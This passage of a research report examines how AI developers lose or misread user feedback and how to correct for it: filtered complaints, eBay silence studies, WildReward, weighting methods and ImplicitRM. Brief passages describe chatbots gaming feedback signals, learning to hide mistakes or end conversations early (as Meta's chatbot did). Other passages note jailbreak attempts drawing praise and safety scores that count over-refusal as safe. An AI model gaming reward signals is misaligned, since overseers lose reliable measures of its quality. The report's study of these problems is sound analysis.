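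For a bug tracker, the developer should chart the number of new reports as well as open ones, because bots that close neglected reports reduce the open count even when the bugs haven't been fixed.

This check can't find a filter that has been in place from the start, because there is no earlier period to compare. It can also miss a new filter if complaints rise at the same time. Suppose a developer normally receives 100 complaints a day. If a faulty update raises that to 125 on the day a new filter starts removing 20% of them, the developer still receives 100.

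### Keeping the records

Most of these checks depend on records that a developer might otherwise discard. If moderators remove a post from public view, the developer needs to keep a private copy, with the date, the rule that applied and the person or program responsible. An auditor who has only a count of removals can't judge whether they were justified. The reason codes should also be specific enough to check, unlike "Entered in error" in Dallas, which could cover almost anything.

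People whose work the ratings measure shouldn't be the only ones with access to them. In Dallas, the Internal Affairs Division received, investigated and stored complaints, and also reconciled the totals. The auditors recommended that a separate oversight office do the reconciliation each year. A developer could give this job to an internal audit team whose pay and promotion don't depend on user approval.

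Wider access also creates a privacy risk, because complaints contain card numbers, medical details and private conversations. The Dallas auditors found that 13 of 47 accounts on the complaints system had been idle for more than 90 days, and seven of those belonged to people who no longer worked there. A private archive of removed posts would need tighter access controls than the Dallas system had.

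The law also limits what a developer can keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, and it bars organizations from keeping identifiable personal data longer than necessary. A hidden copy of a deleted post is still personal data, so a developer can't justify keeping it forever just because an auditor might want it.

Developers can avoid much of the conflict by reviewing removals promptly. A reviewer could sample 20 rejected complaints each week, record a verdict on each, and let the text expire on schedule. The developer could then keep a tally such as "March: 400 rejected for card numbers, 60% of those sampled valid", which identifies nobody unless the group is very small. If a user asks for erasure, the developer deletes the text but can keep an anonymous count of erased complaints. However, once the text is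 gone, the developer can't recheck old verdicts if it later suspects its reviewers were wrong.

Retention rules can also make it harder to follow up with silent users. Sharma and colleagues note that Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. If a company asks a silent user about a conversation after deleting it, neither the company nor the user can reread the model's answer. The company therefore has to ask soon after the conversation.

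### What the law requires and what developers publish

The US Federal Trade Commission's Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials, which took effect on October 21, 2024, restricts how businesses can hide complaints. It bars them from using threats, intimidation or groundless legal claims to prevent or remove a negative review. A business that withholds reviews because they are negative also may not suggest that its site shows all or most of the reviews it received. Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations.

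The rule doesn't cover most of the feedback AI developers collect. According to the FTC staff's guidance, a consumer review is an evaluation published on a site or page meant at least partly for receiving and displaying such evaluations. A thumbs-down that only the company sees and a private support message don't fit that definition. A support forum or bug tracker probably falls outside the rule too, though "at least partly" leaves some room for argument. Nothing in the guidance suggests the rule covers how a company selects training data.

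Even on review pages, a business can put the five-star reviews first without breaking this rule. It can also refuse reviews that mention other products or discuss only customer service, as long as it treats positive and negative reviews alike. Like the privacy filter, such a policy can still remove far more complaints than praise. Other consumer laws may forbid practices that this rule allows. The rule itself does not give customers a right to sue.

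The EU's AI Act calls for providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. But Frik and colleagues found no official standards for how feedback tools should work, and a provider could collect complaints diligently without measuring how many it misses.

No AI developer appears to publish counts of the feedback its filters remove, results of test complaints, or audits of rejected feedback. The closest example is the study of disempowering conversations by Sharma and colleagues, which gives monthly totals of Claude's ratings and the share that were thumbs-ups. The researchers also warn that users may be more likely to rate very good and very bad conversations. An outsider could use the monthly totals to look for sudden falls in the number of ratings, but not to work out how many thumbs-downs were lost before the count.

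## Can users' silence and behaviour stand in for missing ratings?

Following up with silent users costs money and interrupts them, so researchers have also tried to infer satisfaction from what people do unprompted. This work began with online markets, where a buyer and a seller can each choose whether to rate a sale.

### Silence on eBay

In the early 2000s, about 99% of the ratings on eBay were positive. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) estimates how much dissatisfaction those ratings hid, using data from 51,062 rare-coin auctions in 2002. Buyers rated 68% of the sales and sellers rated 77%. In 11.8% of sales, neither rated the other.

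That last figure is higher than chance would produce. If buyers' and sellers' decisions had been unrelated, both would have stayed silent in about 7% of sales (32% × 23%). The capture–recapture formula gives a rough idea of what the excess could mean. If the sales rated by buyers and the sales rated by sellers are treated as two lists, the estimated number of sales that could have drawn a rating is

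34,614 × 39,561 / 29,139 ≈ 47,000.

That leaves about 4,100 sales, or 8%, in which neither side was ever likely to rate. In Dellarocas and Wood's model, these are sales that disappointed both sides.

Their full model also allows for sales that disappointed only one side. It assumes that traders either report their experience honestly or stay silent, then estimates the rates of satisfaction and of reporting that best explain the observed mix of praise, complaints and silence. They prove that the data can't determine these rates without some such restriction. A more detailed version uses the timing of ratings to account for one trader's rating influencing the other's.

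| Buyer's experience | Estimated share of buyers | Chance of rating before the seller has |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 2.6% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

The 79% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of 52% to 97%. The main finding is that mildly dissatisfied buyers hardly ever left a rating. Praise from the seller made them even less likely to leave one, but it made very dissatisfied buyers more likely to complain, probably because a seller who had already rated them could no longer retaliate.

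Nobody checked these estimates against what the buyers thought. A disappointed buyer who left polite praise would violate the honesty assumption. Both sides might also have left a sale unrated because the coin went for a few cents, and the model could wrongly count their indifference as dissatisfaction.

The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) used silence more simply in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*. They divided a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, not just the rated ones, so each silent buyer counted against the seller. In an experiment on eBay, they gave sellers who did well on this measure more prominence in some buyers' search results. Those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again.

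For the coin auctions, this measure would give 67%, well below the estimated 78.9% satisfaction, because it counts satisfied but silent buyers as unhappy. It can still rank sellers correctly if satisfied buyers are equally likely to rate all of them. That wasn't quite true in the coin data, where buyers were less likely to rate experienced sellers, so the measure would disadvantage those sellers.

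Biased ratings can still help buyers tell sellers apart. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model of learning to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95% probability.

### Why silence reveals less about a chatbot

A chatbot developer knows how many responses received no rating, an advantage over eBay's traders, who couldn't see how many of a seller's past buyers had stayed silent. But a chatbot doesn't rate its users, so the developer has no second set of ratings to compare with theirs. A coin sale also has a clear outcome, whereas a conversation may contain ten answers, some good and some bad, and the user may never find out which were which.

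Ratings are also much rarer, with only 1–3% of users giving feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to a figure cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). Silence is a warning sign when most satisfied customers leave a rating. Dellarocas and Wood's simpler model puts dissatisfaction at about 55% among silent buyers, compared with 18.5% among all buyers. In the earlier chatbot example, where 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users rated, silence was a very weak sign of satisfaction, since 180 of the 964 silent users (18.7%) were dissatisfied, compared with 20% of all users.

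### Reading the next message

A user's next message is more informative than a missing rating. A user may correct the answer, repeat the request or swear at the chatbot, and a language model can search millions of conversations for such messages. Cursor, for example, tracks dissatisfied follow-up messages to its coding model.

Researchers disagree about how common this feedback is, even in the same data. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in exchange for sharing them. In a study of feedback in chat logs, Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the second message of 30. Peng and colleagues, who built the reward model WildReward, used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and it labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

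Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Liu and colleagues count a request for something the answer left out as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as positive, because they treat it as a sign of engagement. A request to label the vertical axis of a chart could therefore count as negative in one dataset and positive in the other.

In mid-2025, satisfied follow-up messages to ChatGPT outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than four to one, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). This ratio differs from those found in other studies, but the models were newer, and the users and classifier were different. A developer that keeps the same classifier can use such figures to follow changes over time, but shouldn't read them as the share of satisfied users.

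Classifiers also miss feedback that users write. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, it found 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback, and 61% of those it flagged were correct. Newer models may do better.

### Retries, discarded code and departures

Many users show dissatisfaction without explaining it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites earlier research in which most of the usable feedback in chat logs came from short retries and terse follow-ups. A retry suggests that something was wrong, but someone who wants five birthday party ideas may ask again because the first was good.

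In coding tools, whether the user keeps the code is a more concrete signal. In *SWE-chat* (2026), 59.4% of the code that AI agents wrote survived into users' commits, the saved versions of a project. A later paper, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), gives the figure as 44%, apparently from a different version of the same study. Users didn't directly reject all the code that was lost, because agents also overwrite their own work. *SWE-chat* notes that agents typically do this after the user has pushed back. In those cases the user was dissatisfied, but the log records the change as the agent's own edit.

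Survival was higher, at 65.0%, in sessions where users left the coding to the agent. Those users may have received better code or checked it less. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made 87.7% of later changes to code that agents had written. For code written by one agent, Devin, agents made a larger share of the changes over shorter periods, because Devin tended to revise its own code soon after a project accepted it. A developer that counted every early change as a complaint would misjudge Devin.

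Subtler behaviour is harder to interpret. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* studied mouse movements and eye tracking, and found that behaviour varied widely and depended strongly on the length of the response. A user who spends a long time on an answer may be impressed, confused or reading a long answer.

A user leaving is ambiguous in the same way. Meta reduced some of the noise by measuring whether users returned a week or more later, but whether they return depends on the whole product, so it can't show which answer disappointed someone.

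### Training on what users wrote

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations for each version of the experiment, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, and trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those answers. The table shows the results for WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench has longer, more detailed requests. Higher scores are better on both.

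| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers in random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training sets, the one that used the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which didn't require the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

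Users' complaints often add a wish that wasn't in the original request. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that learned from this to make every pasta recipe vegan would serve most people worse. An AI judge in their study classified only 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

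Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that in Chatbot Arena conversations, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules. These users were encouraging the model to continue.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is more useful than Liu's results suggest, and that the usual tests understate its value. They inserted errors into good answers, such as by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account, not just inactive ones. A model then revised each answer with or without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix it. They also tested revisions on real complaints.

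| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then looked at cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. When the feedback was a real complaint, an AI judge that saw both revisions chose the right one only 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. The judge tended to favour changes in style over corrections to content. Liu and colleagues had also relied on automated judges, so they may have underestimated how much the complaints helped.

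The evidence from real complaints is weaker than the table suggests. Another AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts matched human checks well on the inserted errors but only slightly better than chance on the real complaints. The study also tested revisions of single answers, not training. It does suggest that detail in feedback matters. In a smaller test with inserted errors, telling the model only that its answer was wrong, the equivalent of a thumbs-down without a comment, produced about a third of the gain from explaining the fix.

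### WildReward

Peng and colleagues instead used follow-up messages to train WildReward, which can score new answers.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, created the labels by sorting follow-up messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. It labelled doubtful cases neutral. Because praise was scarce, the researchers reclassified 12,310 neutral examples as positive when the same user had reacted well to a closely related exchange within two turns. They also corrected the labels on complaints about justified refusals, then discarded the remaining neutral messages. This left about 186,000 examples, labelled from 1 for rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction.

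The reward model estimates the chance that a reaction will be above each of the first three levels. Its score is

1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3).

If those chances are 90%, 60% and 10%, the score is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score is meaningful on its own, so it can show that two answers are both likely to disappoint.

The table compares the larger WildReward model's result on each test with the best result among eight reward models trained mostly on comparisons. Each test measures how well a model identifies the better response.

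| Test | WildReward-8B | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward did best on the two tests that most reward accuracy over attractive style. Peng and colleagues think this is because real users complain about long, polished answers that turn out to be wrong. They also found that, for the same amount of data, examples from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. Developers therefore have reason to worry when most of the complaints they receive come from a handful of people.

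The researchers then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. The model's average across six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when an established reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers. The average reached only 58.6% when the researchers generated all the answers before training, instead of generating them with the model as it improved.

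These results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues less than they seem to. Liu's models imitated answers that GPT-4o-mini had tailored to particular complaints, so a misread or idiosyncratic complaint directly shaped an answer the model copied. WildReward learned from the general pattern of reactions, and random errors in the labels partly cancel out over 186,000 examples. Peng and colleagues also did more to remove doubtful examples.

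The two studies also used different baselines. Liu and colleagues used a demanding one, testing whether complaints added anything to what a stronger model could do without them. Peng and colleagues mainly compared WildReward with other reward models. They didn't test how well gpt-oss-120b could grade the same answers without seeing the users' replies, so some of WildReward's skill may come from that model, which labelled its data.

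### Failures that leave no trace

A user who leaves after the first answer sends no follow-up message to classify. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 WildChat conversations, 63% of which had only one user message. An AI annotator judged that 62,557 of the conversations contained a failure. The user gave a clear sign of trouble in only 12% of these, and no overt sign in 79%. The remaining 9% were mixed.

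In the most common kind of invisible failure, which the researchers call a walkaway, the user abruptly stops. In another, the chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. That user isn't dissatisfied, so searching their behaviour for signs of dissatisfaction would miss the failure. In the study of disempowering conversations with Claude, users who had adopted false beliefs even gave above-average ratings.

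The 79% figure depends heavily on the annotator's judgement. Two AI models agreed on most labels, but they could share the same mistakes, and a person who leaves after one answer may have got what they wanted. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the prompts. These models produced far fewer failures, but most were still invisible. That was almost inevitable, since these conversations ended with the model's answer and no user could react. Among the original conversations with more than one user message, about 50% of failures were invisible.

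### When training changes the signal

A developer can correct for an imperfect signal if it knows how often the signal appears after good and bad answers. Suppose that users retry after 30% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, figures the developer learned by asking a random sample of users. Then

estimated share of bad answers = (share retried − 5%) / (30% − 5%).

If users retry after 10% of all answers, the estimate is 5% / 25%, or 20%.

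If the developer then trains the model to avoid retries, the model could learn to give better answers. It could also learn to make its mistakes harder to notice, or to end conversations early, as Meta's chatbot did when it learned to say goodbye. If 20% of answers are still bad but users now retry after only 15% of those, retries fall to 7% of all answers. The same formula then gives an estimate of 8% bad answers, a drop of more than half, although the answers are no better.

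The developer can guard against this by surveying a new random sample of users after each round of training, and by having reviewers check some answers that drew no reaction. It can also leave some signals out of the reward and use them only for monitoring. If retries fall but users discard as much code as before, the model may have learned to prevent retries without improving its work.

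## Can training be corrected for the complaints that are missing?

A developer that knows how often its filter keeps a complaint can correct for the missing complaints without recovering them. The privacy filter in an earlier example kept every thumbs-up but only one in ten thumbs-downs, so 60 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs became 60 and four, and approval appeared to be 94%, not 60%. If the filter picked those four thumbs-downs at random, the developer can count each one ten times, which brings the total back to 40 and approval back to 60%.

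This method is inverse propensity weighting. "Propensity" is the statistical term for the chance that an example reaches the data, and

weight of an example = 1 / its chance of arriving.

A developer with a log of removals could calculate approval from the log's totals, without weighting the remaining complaints. But a reward model learns from the content of complaints, and the content of only four of the 40 is left. The training algorithm therefore multiplies the reward model's error on each of the four by ten, which penalizes the model about as much as all 40 would have.

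The developer has to base each complaint's weight on that complaint's own chance of surviving the filter. Suppose instead that 20 of the 40 complaints concern bank charges and 20 concern poems, and the filter keeps two of the bank complaints and all of the poem complaints, or 55% overall. If the developer multiplies every survivor by 1/0.55, the total returns to 40, but the bank complaints count as fewer than four and the poem complaints as more than 36. The reward model would still learn too little about bank charges.

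### What weighting costs

Weighting also multiplies the effects of chance. In the first example, the number of surviving complaints averages four and typically varies by about 1.9, so the weighted number averages 40 and varies by about 19. Estimated approval is 75% if two complaints survive and 50% if six do. About one time in 70, none survive and the estimate is 100%. Unusual complaints gain influence too, because a single user who objected to a correct total counts as ten.

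This problem shrinks with more data, unlike the bias in the raw figure. With 6,000 thumbs-ups and 4,000 thumbs-downs, the weighted estimate would usually fall within about one percentage point of 60%.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied the method to systems that recommend films and songs. They proved that the weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, if the developer knows the chance of each rating arriving and none of these chances is zero.

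Underestimating the chance that a complaint gets through the filter causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same factor. If the filter keeps one complaint in ten but the developer believes it keeps one in 20, the four remaining complaints count as 80 and approval appears to be 43%. If the developer believes it keeps one in five, they count as 20 and approval appears to be 75%. The first mistake adds 40 complaints that don't exist, while the second omits 20 real ones. Schnabel and colleagues conclude that overestimating a small chance can be worthwhile, because it lowers the weight, which reduces random variation. *PUe* (2026) warns that the bias can become large when a wrong estimate is close to zero.

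Weighting can't replace complaints that had no chance of arriving. Suppose 20 of the 40 complaints contain a card number, and the filter deletes all of them and keeps one in ten of the rest. About two complaints survive, each is weighted by ten, and approval appears to be 75%. Changing the weights would add no information about users who mentioned a card. The developer would have to change the filter, for example to blank out the card number and keep the rest of the message.

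### Estimating the chances

A developer can calculate the weights for its own filter from its records, but it has to estimate the weights for users' silence.

The easiest estimate uses the share of conversations on each topic that drew a rating. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation of chatbot ratings, this method was almost exact when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate within each topic. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate, it missed true satisfaction by 25 percentage points, compared with 36 for the raw average. Topic weights can't correct for differences in how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to rate conversations on the same topic.

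To correct for that, the developer needs to know how opinions are distributed among all users, and Schnabel and colleagues show how to estimate this from a small random sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, 16 users gave a thumbs-up and 20 gave a thumbs-down. If a follow-up survey finds that 80% of all users were satisfied, then about 2% of satisfied users left a rating (16 of 800), compared with about 10% of dissatisfied users (20 of 200). In training, the developer can then give each thumbs-up a weight of 50 and each thumbs-down a weight of 10, so that the weighted ratings represent all 800 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied users.

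Schnabel and colleagues tested this correction on a Yahoo dataset in which 15,400 people had rated songs of their own choice and 5,400 of them had also each rated ten random songs. They used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the weights. Weighting reduced the average squared error of their predictions from 1.89 to 0.99. On a second dataset, about coat shopping, they estimated the weights from recorded facts about the shoppers and the coats, without any random ratings, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the random ratings may not fully explain why the error fell more on the Yahoo data.

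### Doubly robust estimation

Instead of weighting the ratings that arrived, a developer could train a model to predict the ones that didn't. Weighting fails if the estimated chances are wrong, and prediction fails if the predictions are wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines them in a way that needs only one of the two to be right. It adds up the predictions for all conversations, then corrects the total using the ratings that survived:

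estimate = sum of all predictions + sum of (rating − prediction) / chance of surviving.

The second sum covers only the surviving ratings, with a thumbs-up counted as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0.

Suppose 100 users swore during their conversations and 20 of them were satisfied. All 100 rated their conversations. A filter then kept a random tenth of the ratings, two thumbs-ups and eight thumbs-downs. The table shows the estimated number of satisfied users.

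| Method | Developer correctly believes the filter keeps 1 in 10 | Developer wrongly believes it keeps 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 20 | 10 |
| Doubly robust, model correctly predicts 20% satisfaction | 20 | 20 |
| Doubly robust, model wrongly predicts 30% satisfaction | 20 | 25 |

If the predictions are right, the errors on the surviving ratings cancel out whatever their weights. If the weights are right, the correction removes the predictions' mistakes. Good predictions also reduce random variation, because the method multiplies only the prediction errors by the weights, not the whole ratings.

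The guarantee is weaker if the filter removes complaints in particular. In the example, the filter ignored the rating, so the ten ratings that remained represented the other 90. If it had mostly removed thumbs-downs, a model trained on the remaining ratings would have predicted too much satisfaction. A developer who didn't know this would probably also have used the wrong weights, so both halves of the method would have failed for the same reason. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small set of unbiased ratings to correct both the weights and the predictions. Such ratings are expensive, so there are usually few of them.

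*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to RLHF for a different purpose. Its method works if the developer correctly models either people's preferences or the chance that the original chatbot would give each response. That chance has nothing to do with whether a user's complaint reaches the training data, so the method doesn't address missing complaints.

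### Learning from approval alone

All of these corrections need at least some recorded complaints, but some signals have no negative version. Copying an answer can show that a user found it useful, but there is no opposite action for an answer that wasn't. In the heart data that Meta used, a thumbs-down had the same label as no feedback. In positive-unlabelled learning, the developer trains a classifier on this kind of data, which contains known positives and examples of unknown status but no known negatives.

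*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that a doctor has diagnosed. A patient without a diagnosis may be ill but never have seen a doctor. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) adds a case closer to a filter that deletes every complaint. Doctors may test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results, so the negative results are produced and then lost.

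Ordinary weighting can't work here, because a dissatisfied user has no chance of producing a label. Bekker and colleagues instead use the positive labels to work out how many of the silent users were satisfied. Suppose users copy 140 of 1,000 answers, and the developer knows that a satisfied user copies an answer 20% of the time. Each copied answer then represents five satisfied users, one who copied and four who didn't. That makes 700 satisfied users, 560 of them silent. The other 300 silent users must be dissatisfied.

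In training, each silent answer counts as one negative example, and each copied answer counts as five positive examples and *minus* four negative ones. The minus four cancels the negative examples that came from satisfied users who stayed silent. Bekker and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate is unbiased if 20% of satisfied users do copy the answer.

If users copy 140 answers in 1,000, a developer can't tell from that count alone whether 70% of users were satisfied and copied 20% of the time, or 20% were satisfied and copied 70% of the time. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) concludes that a developer who doesn't know how the labels came about needs extra assumptions. A common assumption is that all positives are equally likely to get a label, which here means that users are equally likely to copy any answer that satisfied them. But users probably copy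 recipes more readily than jokes, even when they like both equally.

### ImplicitRM

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to drop that assumption. Several of them work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, and they presented the method, ImplicitRM, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It treats a copied answer as the product of two hidden conditions:

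copied = satisfied × active.

ImplicitRM treats satisfaction and activity as yes-or-no variables. An "active" user is one who would copy a good answer, so a copy appears only if the user is both satisfied and active. ImplicitRM trains a reward model to predict satisfaction and a second model to predict activity, then uses both to divide the silent users into three groups: satisfied but inactive, active but unsatisfied, and neither satisfied nor active.

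| User | Share of all users | Share of silent users |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and active (copies the answer) | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% | – |
| Satisfied but passive | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% | 65% |
| Dissatisfied but active | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | 7% |
| Dissatisfied and passive | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | 28% |

The probability that a silent user is dissatisfied is therefore 0.3 / 0.86, or about 35%. A method that treats silence as disapproval would set this probability to 100%. ImplicitRM trains the reward model as if the silent answer were 65% a positive example and 35% a negative one. It updates the activity model in a similar way, recalculates the groups with the new predictions, and repeats. Bekker and colleagues described a nearly identical procedure in 2018, including the same formula for the 65%.

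Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets that contain a score for every response. They labeled each response satisfactory or unsatisfactory by whether its score was above or below the median, hid most of the labels to imitate copying, and checked how well each method recovered them. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true satisfaction that the predictions explain. An R² of 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and 1 is perfect.

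| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (silence means dissatisfaction) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Compared with the naive method, ordinary weighting did worse on HelpSteer and the doubly robust method did worse on two of the three datasets. Both were designed for data that contain real complaints. Here they had to treat silence as a complaint, and weighting doesn't make those labels more accurate. Methods that allow for satisfied users among the silent did much better. ImplicitRM's lead over the best of them was small, and another method had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

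The correction helps most when few satisfied users leave a sign of their satisfaction. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than the naive method's when one in ten satisfied users left a sign, and about 0.10 higher when nine in ten did.

Wang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of ImplicitRM. One treated every silent user as dissatisfied, and the other stopped updating the predictions of activity. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell to 0.68 for one version and 0.65 for the other, but the paper's text and its results table differ on which version got which score. Treating every silent user as dissatisfied gives the reward model the same training objective as the naive method, so that version should have scored about 0.55, below both reported scores. Some of ImplicitRM's advantage may therefore come from differences in tuning or set-up.

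### Safety after training

The researchers then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two chatbots and had another AI model judge whether the chatbots' answers to harmful requests were safe. The table shows the share of safe answers from the larger chatbot, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B.

| Benchmark | Naive reward model | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 83.8% | 90.6% | 92.6% |
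| StrongReject | 90.1% | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 76.5% | 84.1% | 88.3% |

The smaller chatbot improved by similar amounts. But the judge counted every refusal as safe, and the researchers didn't report how often the chatbots refused harmless requests, so the chatbots may have become too cautious. WildReward's correction for refusals carried the same risk.

The simulated users also "copied" only the safer responses, because Wang and colleagues defined satisfaction in this dataset by how harmless a response was. But a real person who asks for help with malware would copy the answer that provides it. Training on real users' copies could therefore make a chatbot less safe, even if ImplicitRM estimated their satisfaction perfectly.

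### Telling satisfaction from activity

The paper's title calls the method unbiased, and Wang and colleagues prove that it is if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. This is a strong condition, because the estimates come from the same two models that the method trains, and a developer who already knew the true probabilities would have little need for it.

The data alone can't supply the missing complaints. If 70% of users are satisfied and 20% are active, users copy 14% of answers. They copy the same share if 20% are satisfied and 70% are active. But 35% of silent users are dissatisfied in the first case and 93% in the second. Both pairs of predictions fit the data perfectly, so ImplicitRM's updates would leave either pair unchanged. The same is true of a third pair, in which everyone is satisfied and 14% are active. Bekker and colleagues warned about that solution in 2018,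 showing that a training objective of this form is biased even when the developer knows the activity rates, because a model can reduce its measured error to zero by predicting that everyone is satisfied.

Little in ImplicitRM's design steers it towards the right pair of values for satisfaction and activity. Its equations treat the two interchangeably. The models that predict them have the same structure and read the same representation of the text, which comes from a language model that doesn't change during training. If the two models started with equal predictions and learned at the same pace, their predictions would stay equal, and both would settle at the square root of 14%, or about 37%. In practice they start from different random settings, which could push their predictions apart in either direction.

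Taking square roots of the copying rates would still rank answers by how often users copy them. That ranking is misleading if satisfied users copy some kinds of answers more often than others. Suppose 80% of users like an answer to a factual question and half of those users copy it, while 90% like a reply in a casual chat and 5% of those users copy it. The copying rates are 40% and 4.5%, so the predicted satisfaction would be 63% for the factual answer and 21% for the chat reply, although more users liked the chat reply.

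The experiments probably couldn't have revealed this error. Wang and colleagues motivate their method with this contrast between factual questions and chat, but according to their description of the simulation, they hid satisfied users at random, so each had the same chance of leaving a sign. Copying rates then depended only on satisfaction, and a method that mistook one for the other could still score well. The simulation did make dissatisfied users less active than satisfied ones, which breaks the paper's assumption that activity and satisfaction are unrelated once the text is known. That probably did little harm, because dissatisfied users in the simulation never copy anything, even when they are active.

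Search engines have the same problem. A person clicks on a result if they notice it and find it relevant. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) points out that a model can predict clicks accurately while its estimates of relevance are wrong.

Some assumptions help to separate the two factors. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) showed that the data can determine both factors if each follows a logistic curve and the two curves have different parameters. The developer would still have to decide which curve describes satisfaction, because swapping them leaves their product unchanged. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) also estimates both factors at once, and its method matched or beat the leading alternatives on 20 datasets.

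Bekker and colleagues propose assuming that the chance of a label depends on fewer features than the classification does. For a chatbot, activity might depend only on the type of task, while satisfaction depends on the whole answer. All recipes would then have the same activity, so if users copy some more often than others, the difference must come from satisfaction. To calculate actual satisfaction rates, the developer needs one more assumption, such as that the best recipes satisfy everyone. If users copy those 20% of the time, activity is 20%, and a recipe that they copy 14% of the time satisfies 70% of them. ImplicitRM could adopt this restriction by giving its activity model only the type of task as input.

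A more reliable solution is to ask people whether they are satisfied. A survey of 20 randomly chosen users would usually be enough to distinguish 70% satisfaction from 20%, if most of them answered.

### CausalRM and its assumptions

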